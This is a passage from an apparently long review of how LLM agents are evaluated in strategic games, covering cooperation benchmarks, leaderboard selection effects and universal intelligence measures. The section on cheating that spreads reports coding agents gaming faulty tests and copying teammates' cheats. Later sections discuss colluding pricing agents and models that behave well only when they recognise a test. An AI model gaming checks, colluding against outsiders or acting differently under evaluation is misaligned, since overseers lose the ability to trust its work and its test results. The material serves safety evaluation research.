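Affonso concludes that models have converged on competitive play but diverged on cooperation. The evidence for convergence is that an index of competitiveness ranged only from 0.28 to 0.38. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the measures for the competitive games mostly describe how high models bid rather than how often they win. Kaggle Game Arena's poker results show that leading models still differ greatly in their ability to win.

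The models do differ in how much they cooperate, but the 48-fold gap between the top and bottom models is partly due to their co-players. Nine models, including the top four, played only against fixed strategies, such as copying the other player's last move. The 16 cheaper models also played against one another. Comparing responses to the same move largely avoids this problem. After a co-player cooperated, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 93% of the time and GPT-5 Nano 2%.

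An average cooperation rate may also not show why a model cooperates. In most of these games, the players knew there would be ten rounds, so they knew nobody could punish a betrayal in the last one. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 54% of the time in the ninth round and never in the tenth, while Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the tenth. The last-round rate matters to anyone deploying an agent where no one can retaliate.

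### Choices with serious consequences

Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) connect such games to safety in *GT-HARMBENCH*. They had GPT-5.1 match entries from a catalog of about 1,600 AI risks to six simple two-player games and write a story for each match. This produced 1,535 scenarios. In one, a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a defense minister must decide whether to limit autonomous weapons or speed up their deployment, while a rival country makes the same choice.

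In the main test, each model played both sides, without communication. An outcome counts as socially optimal if it gives the two players the largest possible total payoff. On average, the 15 models reached such an outcome in 61% of cases. The table gives these rates in percent, overall and for two of the games, and adds Affonso's cooperation rates for the seven models that both studies tested:

| Model | All six games | Prisoner's Dilemma | Stag Hunt | Affonso's rate |
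|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 87 | 98 | 70 | 70 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81 | 84 | 84 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79 | 75 | 72 | 69 |
| GPT-4o | 76 | 79 | 72 | – |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 72 | 77 | 79 | – |
| GPT-5 Mini | 67 | 66 | 39 | 6 |
| GPT-5.1 | 64 | 44 | 55 | – |
| GPT-5.2 | 63 | 59 | 31 | – |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 63 | 18 | 85 | 57 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 59 | 49 | 64 | 2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 48 | 27 | 85 | – |
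| Gemini 3 Pro | 46 | 9 | 31 | 56 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 46 | 8 | 26 | – |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 35 | 2 | 20 | – |
| Qwen3 30B | 33 | 13 | 38 | – |

The choice of game also affects how models rank. In a Stag Hunt, a player can take a safe payoff or try for a larger one, which they get only if the other player tries for it too. Gemini 3 Flash ties for first in the Stag Hunt but is eleventh in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and across all 15 models the two rankings correlate at 0.55.

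Models can fail without being selfish. In the Battle of the Sexes, both players want to make the same choice but prefer different options. The models chose the same option in only 47% of these scenarios, probably because they could not talk and had no obvious way to settle on one. The overall score therefore reflects both the ability to coordinate and the willingness to cooperate.

The wording also changed the results. When Cobben and colleagues added numerical payoffs to the stories for the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken (a game about who backs down first), the rate of socially optimal outcomes fell by 10.6 percentage points on average. It fell by 15 to 30 points for the GPT-5 family, Gemini 3 Flash and two small models, but hardly changed for Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Pro or Llama 3.3 70B. When models were given only the payoffs, they made the selfish choice in 91% of Prisoner's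 Dilemmas.

These effects help explain why the two studies disagree. For the seven models tested in both, Affonso's cooperation rates have a rank correlation of 0.50 with the overall GT-HARMBENCH scores and 0.36 with the Prisoner's Dilemma scores. A game played once resembles the last round of a longer one, because no one can retaliate afterward. Gemini 3 Pro, which never cooperated in the last round, cooperated in only 9% of the Prisoner's Dilemma stories. GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5 Nano cooperated far more in the stories than in Affonso's games, which give the payoffs without a story. Llama 3.3 70B did too, but adding payoffs to the stories barely changed how often it cooperated, so wording does not fully explain the difference.

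### When partners change

Cooperation can also be the best choice for a selfish player, if the rules make it pay. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, told six models to maximize their own points in four dilemmas. Besides the Prisoner's Dilemma, these were the following:

- In the Public Goods Game, players benefit from a shared pot whether or not they contribute.
- In the Trust Game, one player decides whether to invest and the other whether to share the returns.
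- In the Traveler's Dilemma, each player gains by naming a slightly lower price than the other.

When the models played each game only once, all but GPT-4o almost always made the selfish choice. Even Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so, although it had cooperated in 75% of the Prisoner's Dilemma stories in GT-HARMBENCH. Tewolde and colleagues then added one of four mechanisms:

- **Repetition:** the same players meet again and remember earlier rounds.
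- **Reputation:** players get new partners each round and can see how those partners behaved before.
- **Mediation:** players can let a mediator with a published plan choose for them.
- **Contracts:** players can agree on payments that depend on what each of them does.

Repetition, one of the four mechanisms, can make cooperation the better choice. In this version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if neither does, and a player who betrays a cooperative partner gets 3. After each round there is an 80% chance of another, so a game lasts five rounds on average. Cooperating throughout earns an average of 5 × 2 = 10 points. Betraying a partner in the first round, who then never cooperates again, earns an average of 3 + 4 × 1 = 7. The researchers prove that all four mechanisms can make mutual cooperation a stable choice for selfish players.

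In practice, some mechanisms worked better than others. In the table, 0 is the payoff if everyone defects and 1 is the payoff if everyone cooperates. A score can exceed 1 because contracts let players pay one another.

| Model | No mechanism | Repetition | Reputation | Mediation | Contracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash (no reasoning) | 0.13 | 0.65 | 0.20 | 0.85 | 1.14 |
| Gemini 3 Flash (reasoning) | 0.09 | 0.63 | 0.28 | 0.87 | 1.06 |
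| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.11 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.86 | 0.56 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.14 | 0.59 | 0.33 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.09 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| GPT-4o | −0.13 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.45 |
| Average | 0.07 | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.70 | 0.80 |

When partners changed every round, the average score fell from 0.59 to 0.32, and it fell to 0.23 when models could also see how their partners' earlier partners had behaved. The first two scores each have an error of about 0.14, so the size of the first drop is uncertain. The models seem to have used reputations poorly, since they cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no history. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning ranked first under repetition and last under reputation, but the errors are too large to establish a reversal.

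The score here is the model's own payoff, so a high score does not show that a model is cooperative. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most of the one-shot games and scored lowest, because the other models took advantage of it. In GT-HARMBENCH, which counts both players' payoffs, GPT-4o ranks second among the five models in both studies. A similar tendency to cooperate can therefore raise a model's rank in one benchmark and lower it in the other.

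### Cheating that spreads

A model that follows the rules when tested alone may not follow them in a group. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with one faulty test, which correct code would fail. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy the test and told agents to report any problem they could not solve. Working alone, 7% of the agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna cheated. In teams, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat that the system had marked as accepted.

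Part of this increase came from the instructions. When Vaid told agents working alone that the system accepted any code that passed the visible tests, 44% cheated. But seeing one accepted cheat raised the rate to 96%. Marking cheats as rejected only partly prevented further cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected almost every cheat, yet 34% of the agents that saw one went on to cheat.

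The effect also differed between models. Seeing one accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 17% to 58% for GPT-5.6-terra and from 9% to 86% for GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 therefore cheated slightly less than GPT-5.6-terra before seeing the cheat and much more afterwards. With 78 agents in each group, only the first difference could plausibly be chance. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

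That result does not show that one company's models resist bad examples in general. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats in up to 85% of its submissions, while GPT-5.5 did so in less than 1%. The two studies don't contradict each other, because the model versions and types of cheating differ, but the ranking in one setting is not a reliable guide to the ranking in the other.

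Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbors and none of the work was labeled as accepted. Of the agents with a cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. But on a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread of cheating depends heavily on the task. All of the experiments used programming problems with one faulty test, but they show that an agent that behaves well on its own may still behave badly in a group.

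### When cooperation is harmful

Agents can also cooperate at other people's expense. Affonso cites earlier experiments in which pricing algorithms learned to collude without instructions. Suppose two sellers earn 10 each if both keep prices high and 6 each if both lower them, and the lower prices save their customers 12 in total. A benchmark that adds up only the sellers' payoffs would score high prices above low ones, by 20 to 12. If it also counted the customers' savings, low prices would score higher, by 24 to 20.

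GT-HARMBENCH has this weakness because its measure of social benefit includes only the two players. The same problem arises when one agent checks another's work, because a reviewer that hides a teammate's cheating is cooperating with the teammate but acting unsafely.

One reply is that cooperation looks dangerous in these examples only because the evaluator leaves out the interests of some of the people affected. An evaluator can add payoffs for customers, users and anyone else the agents' choices affect. Refusing to cooperate can also be dangerous. In the story about autonomous weapons, both countries end up worse off if neither accepts limits.

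This reply is convincing when the evaluator can identify the people affected, but it means that a high cooperation rate is not enough to show that an agent is safe. A better test would pair each scenario with a second one in which the same joint action harms outsiders. An agent would score well only if it cooperated in the first and refused in the second.

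## Can one benchmark be enough?

The same agents can come out in one order when evaluators count wins, in another when they count cooperation, and in a third when they look for harmful behavior. Results like these suggest a general argument against relying on any single benchmark:

1. The order of the agents differs between games by more than chance explains.
2. Every benchmark fixes its games, its co-players and its scoring, and so fixes how much each ability counts.
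3. No set of weights is right for every purpose.

So no single benchmark ranks all agents in an order that serves every purpose. But a benchmark might still rank some pairs of agents correctly for every purpose, or all of the agents correctly for one purpose.

### Pairs that never change places

Two agents can finish in a different order in different games, as Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 clearly did in chess and poker. But among the eight models that played chess, poker and Werewolf in Kaggle Game Arena, 12 of the 28 pairs finished in the same order in all three games. GPT-5.2, for example, always finished ahead of both Claude models, both Grok models and GPT-5-mini. No weighted average of the three games' scores can reverse the order of these 12 pairs. For each of the other 16 pairs, an evaluator could put either model ahead by giving one game enough weight, although luck may explain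 why a few of these pairs changed order between games.

Sometimes one model leads almost everywhere. GPT-5-mini led all five families of games in the 22-game tournament, so it would come first whatever weights an evaluator gave the families. Its lead is less secure if the evaluator weights games individually, because the tiny Qwen3-1.7B came first in three of them.

A more serious objection is that most benchmarks seem to measure largely the same thing. The card-game study found signs of a general skill, and the evidence outside games is stronger. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analyzed 96 language-model versions that all had scores on the same twelve benchmarks, none of them a game. A single dimension accounted for 79% of the variation in scores, and the rankings from pairs of benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.79. Four of the benchmarks imitate paid work, but they did not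 form a separate factor.

If scores roughly follow a bell curve, about one pair of models in five will change places between two benchmarks with a correlation of 0.79. Part of the agreement comes from comparing old models with new ones. Release date explains about half of the variation in the main factor, and when Zhu removed the effect of date, the factor's share of the variation common to the benchmarks fell from 75% to 60%. Someone choosing among this month's leading models should therefore expect less agreement than these correlations suggest.

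### Where the weights come from

The claim that every benchmark fixes weights is hard to dispute, because even an evaluator who lets readers decide how much each game counts has already chosen the games, the co-players and the scoring.

Even if no weights suit every purpose, people usually have a particular purpose. In the earlier example of two games, agent A scores 0.8 and 0.4, agent B scores 0.5 and 0.6, and A leads whenever the first game has more than 40% of the weight. If the first game is a price negotiation and the second is a scheduling task, a company should prefer A if 80% of its work is negotiation and B if only 20% is.

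Neither company needs exact weights, so a rough idea of the purpose is often enough. On this view, a single benchmark can be enough for one job, but the ranking will change with the job.

### A universal measure

Another reply is that one set of weights might be special. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" and turn this into a formula that covers every environment a computer could simulate. An environment here is anything that receives the agent's actions and sends back observations and rewards, so a game with fixed co-players is one example. The score of an agent π is

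Υ(π) = sum over all environments μ of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in environment μ, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so an environment that takes 5 bits counts a quarter as much as one that takes 3.

There are infinitely many environments, so equal weights are impossible. Legg and Hutter give simple ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts. Most people asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10. A more complicated formula also fits the first four numbers and gives 58, but that answer would be marked wrong on an intelligence test.

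The measure works well in some cases. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue gets a very low score because it can only play chess, which is one fairly complex environment among many. A simple program that remembers which actions brought rewards would score higher.

The measure is hard to use as a practical test because no program can compute K exactly, so Legg and Veness (2011) worked on an approximation in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by performance across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor as the basis for the weights.

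### The choice of reference machine

The deeper problem is that a program's length depends on its language. Legg and Hutter's formula needs a reference machine, an idealized computer that fixes this language. They argue that the choice of machine matters little, because a translation program of fixed length can convert programs for one machine into programs for another. Changing machines therefore changes K by at most a constant number of bits.

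But a difference of a few bits can change a ranking. If the negotiation game takes 3 bits and the scheduling game takes 5, their weights are 1/8 and 1/32, and A leads B by 0.113 to 0.081. On a machine where the lengths are swapped, B leads by 0.091 to 0.075. A ten-bit difference in length would change a game's weight by a factor of about a thousand.

In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015), the latter of whom helped propose the measure, prove that the choice of reference machine can change an agent's score almost without limit. Their main example is AIXI, a theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score on a given reference machine. The proof adds an environment that gives no reward ever again if the agent's first action is the one AIXI would take, and full reward forever otherwise. On a machine that gives this environment 99% of the weight, AIXI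 scores at most 0.01, while an agent that starts differently scores at least 0.99. By a similar method, they show that any agent a computer can run, even one that does nothing, comes close to the top score on some machine.

A defender can answer that these machines are contrived, and Leike and Hutter agree that they are unnatural, but it is hard to say what a natural machine would be. One could require short translations to and from a standard machine, but the standard would still have to be chosen. Leike and Hutter also describe an earlier attempt to find a natural machine based on how easily machines simulate one another, which failed because the average it needed does not exist.

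Someone may yet find a convincing reference machine, but its weights would still favor environments with short descriptions, which is of little use to a company that needs a negotiator. A universal measure would help compare general ability, but it would not replace measures made for other purposes. Any program that generates games has the same problem on a smaller scale, because the way its designers describe the rules determines which games are common.

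### Construct validity

Stating a benchmark's purpose helps only if its games measure the abilities that purpose requires. Researchers call this construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures.

Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) argue in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* that no benchmark can have construct validity as a test of general ability. The title comes from a children's book in which Grover visits a museum that claims to hold everything in the world. The museum has one room for carrots and another for things on a wall, but the door marked "Everything Else" leads outside.

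The main examples Raji and colleagues use are ImageNet, a large collection of labeled pictures, and GLUE, a set of English language tasks. Many researchers treated high scores on these as progress toward general vision or general language understanding. But GLUE's creators chose its tasks from 30 suggestions by colleagues, partly for practical reasons such as licensing and file formats, and 45% of the pictures in one version of ImageNet came from the United States. Raji and colleagues mostly don't discuss games, but a set of games has the same weakness if evaluators chose them because they were familiar or easy to program.

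A small sample can represent a much larger class if someone defines the class and draws from it fairly, so the museum comparison goes too far in one respect. The card-game study sampled this way, which is why its results could predict the order of ten models in new games so accurately. But nobody has a list of all strategic situations to draw from, so the objection holds against claims about general strategic ability, though it is weaker against claims about one well-defined kind of game.

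In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Only 17% of the benchmarks included any test items chosen at random from a defined set, 53% came with some evidence of construct validity, and 16% used error estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Of the benchmarks that defined what they measured, 48% relied on a contested definition. These percentages are approximate, because the reviewers' judgments were only moderately consistent when two of them read the same paper.

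Later papers disagree about how much this matters. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) concludes that many benchmarks are largely useless and misleading. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) is more careful, noting that missing error estimates do not make every reported difference noise. The more careful view is better because a benchmark can be valid even if its makers never checked, though readers then have to look for evidence of its validity themselves.

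*Measurement Without Validity* (2026) lists the kinds of evidence to look for. Applied to a Werewolf rating that someone offers as a measure of deception, they lead to these questions:

- Does the test cover the whole ability? Werewolf involves lying to rival players, but not, for example, lying to a user about whether a job is finished.
- Does the score predict something outside the test, such as how often the agent deceives people at work?
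- Does it agree with other tests of deception and disagree with tests of unrelated abilities?

There is already reason for doubt on the last point, because the secret-team ratings in the 22-game tournament correlated strongly with exam scores.

Changing the scoring can also change what a test measures. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) argues that researchers have treated three measures of success as interchangeable: a benchmark's own score, a language-model judge's verdict, and checks on the record of actions. An agent can complete a task while breaking the policy it was supposed to follow, and some of these methods may miss the violation.

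### Choosing which results to publish

Even a valid benchmark gives a misleading ranking if developers can choose which results to publish. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined about two million match-ups on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on human votes that later became LMArena. It found that a few companies could test several versions of a model in private and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4.

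The best of several scores is usually partly due to luck. To demonstrate this, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a model. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models between them. Each score had an error of about 20 points in either direction, so a gap of this size is unsurprising. With such errors, the best of 27 identical copies would on average score about 20 points too high.

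Larger gains require versions that really differ. Singh and colleagues report such gains from a simulation, but their size is unclear because the paper gives them as about 100 points for 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. Choosing the better of two different versions is also less clearly a distortion, provided the company releases the version it tested, but Singh and colleagues found that the leaderboard did not guarantee this.

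Companies can also train models to do well on a particular benchmark. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Chatbot Arena data in a model's training examples from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but its performance on other tasks improved little. Several of the researchers disclose that they work for Cohere, which enters its own models on the leaderboard, so they have an interest in the outcome. The experiment with identical copies doesn't depend on that interest.

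Game arenas face the same risk if developers can enter many scaffolds and withdraw the weak ones. Publishing every entry would remove most of the advantage of doing this, and so would a final round on held-out games, as in the Concordia Contest.

### Passing and failing a safety test

Safety tests are also limited because a pass is less informative than a failure. A single act of sabotage against a teammate shows that an agent can do it, but a test without sabotage shows only that it did not happen under those conditions.

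A clean record proves little about how rarely an agent fails. If an agent misbehaves with probability p, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. In Vaid's experiments on cheating, Claude Opus 5.5 behaved well in all 84 cases in which it saw a teammate's accepted cheat. An agent with a failure rate of 3.5% would still have a 5% chance of producing that record. The true rate could therefore plausibly be as high as 3.5%, or 35,000 failures in a million similar cases.

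Running more trials lowers the upper limit on the true cheating rate, but only for the conditions tested. None of Vaid's 3,055 agents cheated on one problem, so the true rate for that problem is probably below about 0.1%, if the agents' decisions were independent. That limit does not apply to the problem on which cheating spread.

Failures also need checking, because an agent may have misread the instructions or done what the prompt asked. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) provides a scheme for grading studies of dangerous behavior. To get the best grade for construct validity, a study must address other explanations, such as memorization and obedience to instructions. It must also distinguish the behavior from similar ones, for example strategic deception from telling users what they want to hear.

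A clean record is even less reassuring if the model can recognize tests. If an agent misbehaves in 10% of real cases but never when it recognizes a test, and it recognizes 95% of tests, the evaluator would see a failure rate of 0.5%. Running more trials would only make this wrong estimate more precise. Games are easy to recognize as tests because the prompt usually begins with the rules. An evaluator could detect the problem by comparing pairs of scenarios that differ only in how much they look like a test. Under the same grading scheme, such studies must also distinguish a model's awareness of its situation from a general habit of following instructions.

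One benchmark can be enough for a narrow claim. Game Arena's poker results are good evidence that GPT-5.2 won more than Gemini 3 Pro in two-player Texas Hold'em against the opponents and under the rules tested. Vaid's results likewise support a claim about how often Claude Opus 5.5 copies a cheat on one kind of problem. Raji and colleagues recommend benchmarks like these, which have a concrete and limited task. But anyone who wants to apply the results elsewhere must show that the new situation resembles the test.

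A single benchmark can therefore be enough to reject an agent on safety grounds, but not to approve it for general use. This is because one well-checked failure disproves the claim that an agent never does something, while no number of passes on one test can prove that claim.

### Profiles instead of one score

If a single score leaves out too much, evaluators can publish a profile with a separate score for each kind of game. Profiles can show uneven performance like that of GPT-5.4, which was strong at ordinary tasks in the survival game ALEM but weak at joint ones.

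How much a profile adds is uncertain. Zhu tested this by hiding the scores on one work benchmark at a time and predicting them from the other eleven. Summarizing the eleven with three numbers instead of one reduced the squared error by 0.037 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055), or about 4% of the variation in scores. The single number did better with prediction methods based on decision trees, but those methods were less accurate. Profiles may add more for games, where results often disagree more than they do across these benchmarks, but an extra score isn't necessarily useful.

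Profiles also take more work to produce, because each score needs enough episodes of its own. With ten models and five kinds of games, there are 225 comparisons between pairs of models. If all the models were equally good, about 11 of these would still look significant at the usual 5% level.

Separate scores for each game also make selective reporting easier. Qwen3-1.7B came last overall in the 22-game tournament, but its developer could truthfully advertise first place in three games. A single score agreed on in advance leaves developers less room to do this.

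### A ranking for each context

*Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* goes beyond a profile's fixed list of columns with NashEval, a method that can pick winners separately for each prompt, task or group of users. For each context, NashEval computes a version of the maximal lottery described earlier, and the winners are the agents with a probability above zero.

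Records usually compare only a few agents in any one context, so NashEval first predicts the missing comparisons from similar contexts. It then corrects these predictions using its errors on the recorded comparisons, giving more weight to the kinds of comparison that rarely appear in the records.

One test used ten language models and 8,742 prompts from the RouterBench collection, and another used five trained driving programs in 256 settings. Both measured exploitability, the margin by which an ideal opponent who knows the best choice for each context would beat the method's choices, so a perfect score is zero.

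| Method | Language models | Driving programs |
|---|---|---|
| One lottery for all contexts | 0.423 | 0.105 |
| Bradley–Terry for each context, with correction | 0.395 | 0.099 |
| NashEval | 0.380 | 0.066 |

The improvement is small for the language models. An exploitability of 0.380 means that the ideal opponent would still win about 69% of the time if there were no ties. Most of the gain over the single lottery also appears in the Bradley–Terry ratings, which account for context but cannot represent cycles. NashEval did much better on the driving programs. In simulations with only one voter, where no cycles occur, it had no clear advantage.

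The method also requires strong assumptions. Every comparison must have some chance of appearing in every context, and whether it appears must not depend on who would win. Developers who withdraw bad results would violate the second condition. Users also get an unranked set of winners, and they have to trust a statistical model for contexts in which few agents have competed.

### A model for each opponent

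Someone who can use several models doesn't need to name a single winner at all. Mammadli, Woisetschläger and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions*, studied how to choose a model for a given game and opponent. They used ten freely downloadable models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, and five games. Besides Chicken and the Stag Hunt, these were the following:

- In Colonel Blotto, two players divide a budget among several battlefields, and the larger amount wins each one.
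- In Cournot Duopoly, two firms choose how much to produce, and their total output sets the price.
- In the Vickrey Auction, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid.

These are the payoffs of three of the models, on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Model | Chicken | Blotto | Cournot | Stag Hunt | Vickrey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite4.1 3B | 87.5 | 50.6 | 26.0 | 74.3 | 74.3 |
| Llama3.3 70B | 69.9 | 50.4 | 48.9 | 75.7 | 73.8 |
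| Qwen3.5 35B | 83.7 | 50.3 | 42.0 | 77.2 | 71.4 |

IBM's small Granite model scores far above the much larger Llama in Chicken and far below it in Cournot, and both gaps are much larger than the error. In Colonel Blotto, nearly all of the ten models spread their budgets evenly, so all ten scored between 48.5 and 50.6 and their order means very little.

Mammadli and colleagues then tested whether a program could exploit such differences. The score was the average of the payoff and the saving in computing costs. The table compares the best single model for each game with three ways of choosing a model. A lookup table is given the opponent's identity and picks the model with the best earlier results against that opponent. Thompson sampling tries the models during play and gradually favors those that do well. In the third method, a language model reads the record of earlier rounds and chooses.

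| Method | Chicken | Blotto | Cournot | Stag Hunt | Vickrey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table, opponent known | 92.8 | 73.0 | 80.7 | 92.2 | 86.7 |
| Best single model | 91.9 | 75.1 | 72.6 | 90.9 | 85.8 |
| Thompson sampling | 85.1 | 71.2 | 47.7 | 76.1 | 74.8 |
| Language model decides | 61.0 | 46.9 | 26.9 | 46.6 | 54.4 |

Knowing the opponent helped substantially only in Cournot. The opponents may not have been identical in every row, so gains of about one point in the other games mean little. Without that knowledge, every method Mammadli and colleagues tried did worse than the best single model, which was Mistral-Nemo in every game except Cournot. One ranking would have been nearly good enough for a buyer who cares as much about cost as about payoffs.

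The lookup table takes many matches to build. Mammadli and colleagues ran each pairing 300 times in each game, and the share of differences between models that they could detect kept rising until about 150 runs. Adding a new model or opponent would require new matches. The opponent can also change. When both sides used programs to choose their models in Cournot, methods designed for changing opponents scored lower than ordinary Thompson sampling.

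The models in these games could not talk to each other, so it is unclear how well the approach would work for negotiation or Werewolf. Anyone who switches between ten models would also have to test all ten for safety, since any of them might act.
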